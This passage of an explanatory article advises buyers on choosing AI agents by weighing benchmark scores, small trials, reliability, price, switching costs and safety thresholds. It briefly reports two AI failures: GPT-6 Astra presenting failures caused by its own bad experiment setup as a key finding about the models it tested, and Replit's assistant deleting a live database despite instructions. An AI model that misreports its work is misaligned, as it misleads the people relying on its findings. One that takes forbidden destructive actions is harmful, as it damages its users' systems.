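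Public scores still carry some information about quite different work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026 for three models that also appear on Senior SWE-Bench:

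| Model | Senior SWE-Bench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.7% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | 6.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on coding scores and on freelance work, but Fable 5's four-point lead over Opus 4.8 in coding corresponds to almost twice the success rate on freelance work. Three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so the match is weak evidence against Microsoft's claim that a benchmark score carries no information about work the benchmark didn't test. That claim is also hard to reconcile with using scores to make a shortlist.

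### Reliability

A success rate does not show how a system fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) compares two systems with the same success rate. One always fails on the same identifiable tasks, so its owner can send those tasks to a person. The other fails on different tasks each time, so its owner has to check all of its work.

The comment draws on a study of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The later version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15. It ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately caused technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability. Agents often coped with a broken connection but failed when a request was reworded.

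Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly because the study gives full marks for consistency of outcomes whether an agent always passes a task or always fails it, so a weak model can score well by failing hard tasks every time. A buyer should therefore compare consistency only among systems that succeed often enough to be useful.

### What a trial on one's own tasks can settle

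A buyer who tests systems on their own work doesn't have to wonder whether a benchmark lead will carry over to it, but the trial is usually small, so chance has more effect on the result. If two systems disagree on 15% of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the lead is about 7.6 points. A system that is truly three points better will then come out ahead only about 78% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

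Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten scenarios. With ten, the result can be significant only if the systems disagree on at least six, and if they disagree on exactly six, one system has to win all six. Two systems that disagree on 15% of scenarios would usually differ on one or two of the ten.

Small trials are much better at finding large differences and common faults. A fault that affects one task in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten tasks. A fault that affects 3% of tasks has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100.

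Reading the results also shows what kind of mistakes a system makes. In Epoch AI's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader of that report learns to check how the system set up an experiment before believing its conclusions, which they couldn't learn from a score of 65%. Epoch AI also now partly automates making basic charts, because in the trials Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one on the first try most of the time.

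The trial should use the buyer's own agent software, because the choice of software can change the results. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a small version of GPT-5.4 scored almost 15 points higher with Codex than with a plain command-line program. METR's method is also worth copying. Its reviewers judged human and AI-written fixes without being told which were which, and their decisions on the human fixes showed how strict they were. Without that comparison, the raw approval rates would have made the models look even further from human standards.

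A buyer should still weigh the benchmark result after running a trial. Suppose A leads B by three points on a benchmark, with a standard error of 1.73, and B then wins the buyer's 100-task trial by two points. If the benchmark's tasks were just like the buyer's, the much larger benchmark should count for more, and B would have to win the trial by well over ten points to be the better choice. If A's lead on the buyer's work could differ from its benchmark lead by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of three points, B would have to win by about four. Deciding by the trial alone makes sense when the buyer's work is unlike the benchmark, but otherwise a small trial can easily favor the weaker system.

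### Price

Buyers can choose on price when neither the benchmark nor the trial separates the candidates. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, running each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 runs. The runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5, and the median run took 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1 and 9.7 with Opus 5. With so few tasks, either model could actually be several points better, but nothing in the results favours Opus 5, so a Rails developer should choose Fable 5.1 because it is cheaper and faster.

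The choice is harder when the system with the higher score costs more. Suppose A costs 60 cents a task and B costs 30. A is worth its price if

lead × value of a solved task > price difference

where the value of a solved task is how much better off the buyer is if the task succeeds than if it fails, including the cost of putting an ordinary failure right. With a lead of three points, A pays only if a solved task is worth more than 0.30 / 0.03, or $10.

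The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. If the lead is 6.4 points, A justifies its higher price only when a solved task is worth at least about $4.70. If it is −0.4, A is both worse and more expensive, so B is the better choice whatever a solved task is worth. A buyer whose solved tasks are worth $3 can choose B without further testing, because even the largest lead in the interval wouldn't justify A's price. At $15 per solved task, A needs a lead of two points to break even. The best estimate of the lead is above that, which favours A. For a buyer who had no prior view of the lead, the probability that A is the better choice is about 72%.

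The analyst firm Signal65 compares systems by how many tasks they complete correctly per $100. It reports 41 for Claude Fable 5.1, 74 for Claude Opus 5 and 1,295 for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. By this measure, B beats A by about 243 to 127, whatever a solved task is worth. This is the right comparison for a buyer with a fixed budget and more tasks than the budget can cover. A company that has to deal with every task also pays for the failures, and Signal65 acknowledges that the value of the more expensive system depends on that cost.

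If the buyer can tell when a result is wrong, using both systems may be better than choosing one. In the running example, at least one system solves 410 of the 500 tasks, or 82%. Running B first and giving A only the tasks that B fails would cost

$0.30 + 0.27 × $0.60 ≈ $0.46 per task

This costs less than A alone and solves six percentage points more of the tasks. The saving disappears if checking B's results costs more than about 14 cents a task, although the extra solved tasks may still be worth paying for. The calculation also assumes that the checks are accurate.

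### Switching costs and rare failures

Changing systems also costs money. Microsoft warns that instructions that worked with the old model may stop working, and that the new model may choose different tools. If the change costs $6,000 in staff time and the company runs 10,000 tasks a month, it adds five cents to the cost of each task over a year. If the company expects to choose again in three months because new models keep arriving, the change adds 20 cents per task.

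A rare but serious failure can matter even more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If A causes one more $2,000 accident than B in every 5,000 tasks, that adds 40 cents to A's cost per task.

These costs change the value at which A becomes worthwhile, for the same three-point lead:

| Situation | A pays if a solved task is worth more than | Choice at $15 |
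|---|---|---|
| New purchase, no serious failures | $10.00 | A |
| Company has B and would keep A for a year | $11.67 | A |
| Company has B and would keep A for three months | $16.67 | B |
| Company has A, and B would stay for three months | $3.33 | A |
| New purchase, A causes the extra accidents | $23.33 | B |
| New purchase, B causes the extra accidents | any value | A |

Excluding accidents, A's advantage at $15 is only 15 cents a task. One extra $2,000 accident in about 13,000 tasks would cancel it. A trial of 100 tasks has only a 2% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 5,000 tasks, so a clean trial provides almost no evidence about this risk.

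The buyer can often reduce the damage from accidents without measuring how often they happen. For example, the buyer can block an agent from deleting records and have a person approve payments above a certain size. If these controls cost less than the accidents they prevent, they may also make the cheaper or more capable system usable again.

### When more testing is worth its price

If the new purchase handles 120,000 tasks a year and each solved task is worth $15, one point of performance is worth $18,000 a year. A costs $36,000 a year more, which is the value of two points, so its net advantage is one point, with the same standard error of 1.73. The expected loss from choosing A is 0.30 points, or about $5,400 a year, so more testing can't be worth more than that on average.

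A 100-task trial is worth far less, because it usually wouldn't overturn the benchmark result. If the benchmark's tasks are just like the buyer's, the average gain from the trial is about $450 over the year. Running both systems costs $90 in fees, but preparing the tasks and grading 200 results would probably cost more than the trial is worth.

The answer changes if the buyer is unsure whether the benchmark lead will carry over to their own work. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of three points, the same trial is worth about $9,000. Nearly all of that value comes from learning how the systems do on the buyer's work rather than from reducing chance error in the benchmark. A buyer with unusual work should therefore run a trial even when a benchmark lead is statistically significant.

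The value of a trial also grows with the number of tasks. At 500 tasks a month instead of 10,000, the $9,000 falls to about $460. A buyer with that little work may reasonably rely on public scores, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. If new models mean the choice lasts only three months, a single trial is worth about a quarter as much. But a company that compares systems regularly can reuse the tasks and grading rules, which spreads the cost of preparing them.

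### The smallest lead worth caring about

A buyer who runs a trial has to decide how large to make it. The statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed a method in 1954 for designing experiments to find the best of several options. The experimenter chooses the smallest difference that matters and how often the experiment should pick the best option when the difference is at least that large. Those two choices determine the number of observations. Statisticians call the range of smaller differences the indifference zone, because the experimenter doesn't mind which option wins there.

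Bechhofer worked with averages that follow a normal curve and have a known variance. Adapting the method to a paired comparison of two systems that disagree on 15% of tasks gives roughly these numbers:

| Smallest lead that matters | Tasks to pick the better system 90% of the time | Tasks to pick it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 270 | 450 |
| 5 points | 100 | 160 |
| 7 points | 50 | 80 |

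A significance test would need about 1,300 tasks to detect a three-point lead with 80% power. Bechhofer's method needs far fewer because the buyer picks whichever system scores higher, even if the lead isn't significant. A shortlist of five systems needs about 70% more tasks per system than a shortlist of two for the same 95% guarantee.

If the true lead is inside the indifference zone, the trial may well pick the weaker system, but that system will be worse by less than the amount the buyer said they could ignore. With two systems and 450 tasks, the buyer can therefore be 95% sure of choosing a system within three points of the better one, whatever the true lead. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, showed that Bechhofer's guarantee can be made stronger without lowering its probability when picking the best of any number of options.

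The buyer should set the zone before seeing the results, based on what a point is worth. For the company with 120,000 tasks a year, three points are worth $54,000 a year, which is a lot to ignore. At 500 tasks a month, they are worth $2,700 a year, and the buyer might reasonably accept a wider zone and a smaller trial.

When the prices differ, the zone should be centered on the break-even lead instead of zero. The company that values a solved task at $15 needs to know whether A's lead is above or below two points, so knowing only that A is better than B isn't enough. If the company can ignore differences of up to three points from that break-even lead, either choice is acceptable when A's lead is between −1 and 5 points.

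### Safety thresholds

A buyer who must choose between two acceptable systems can go by the best estimate, because rejecting one means taking the other. A buyer checking a single system against a safety threshold can refuse to deploy it. If wrongly deploying the system would do much more harm than wrongly refusing it, the buyer should judge it by the unfavourable end of the interval.

How confident a buyer should be that a system is safe enough depends on how much more harmful a wrong deployment would be than a wrong refusal. Requiring 95% confidence makes sense if it would be 19 times as harmful, because a 5% chance of the larger harm is then as bad as a 95% chance of the smaller one. If the ratio is higher, the buyer should require more confidence.

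Suppose a company will let an agent issue refunds only if it breaks the refund rules in fewer than 1% of cases. In a trial of 100 cases, the agent breaks none. An agent with a true rate of almost 3% would still do that one time in twenty, so the company can't yet conclude that the agent meets the threshold. It would need 299 cases with no breach, or 473 with one. The same reasoning applies to a minimum success rate, except that the lower end of the interval must meet the requirement. A's 76% on 500 tasks has an interval that starts at 72.3%, so A meets a requirement of 70% but hasn't yet shown that it meets one of 75%.

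*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look good on average. It recommends setting minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial into normal use, with higher minimums if the agent works unsupervised. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when no one checks its work.

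For the most serious harms, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. One industrial safety standard cited in the study requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tasks that resemble the real work, with no dangerous failures. A buyer who needs that level of safety has to rely on limits on what the agent can do, whichever system scores higher.
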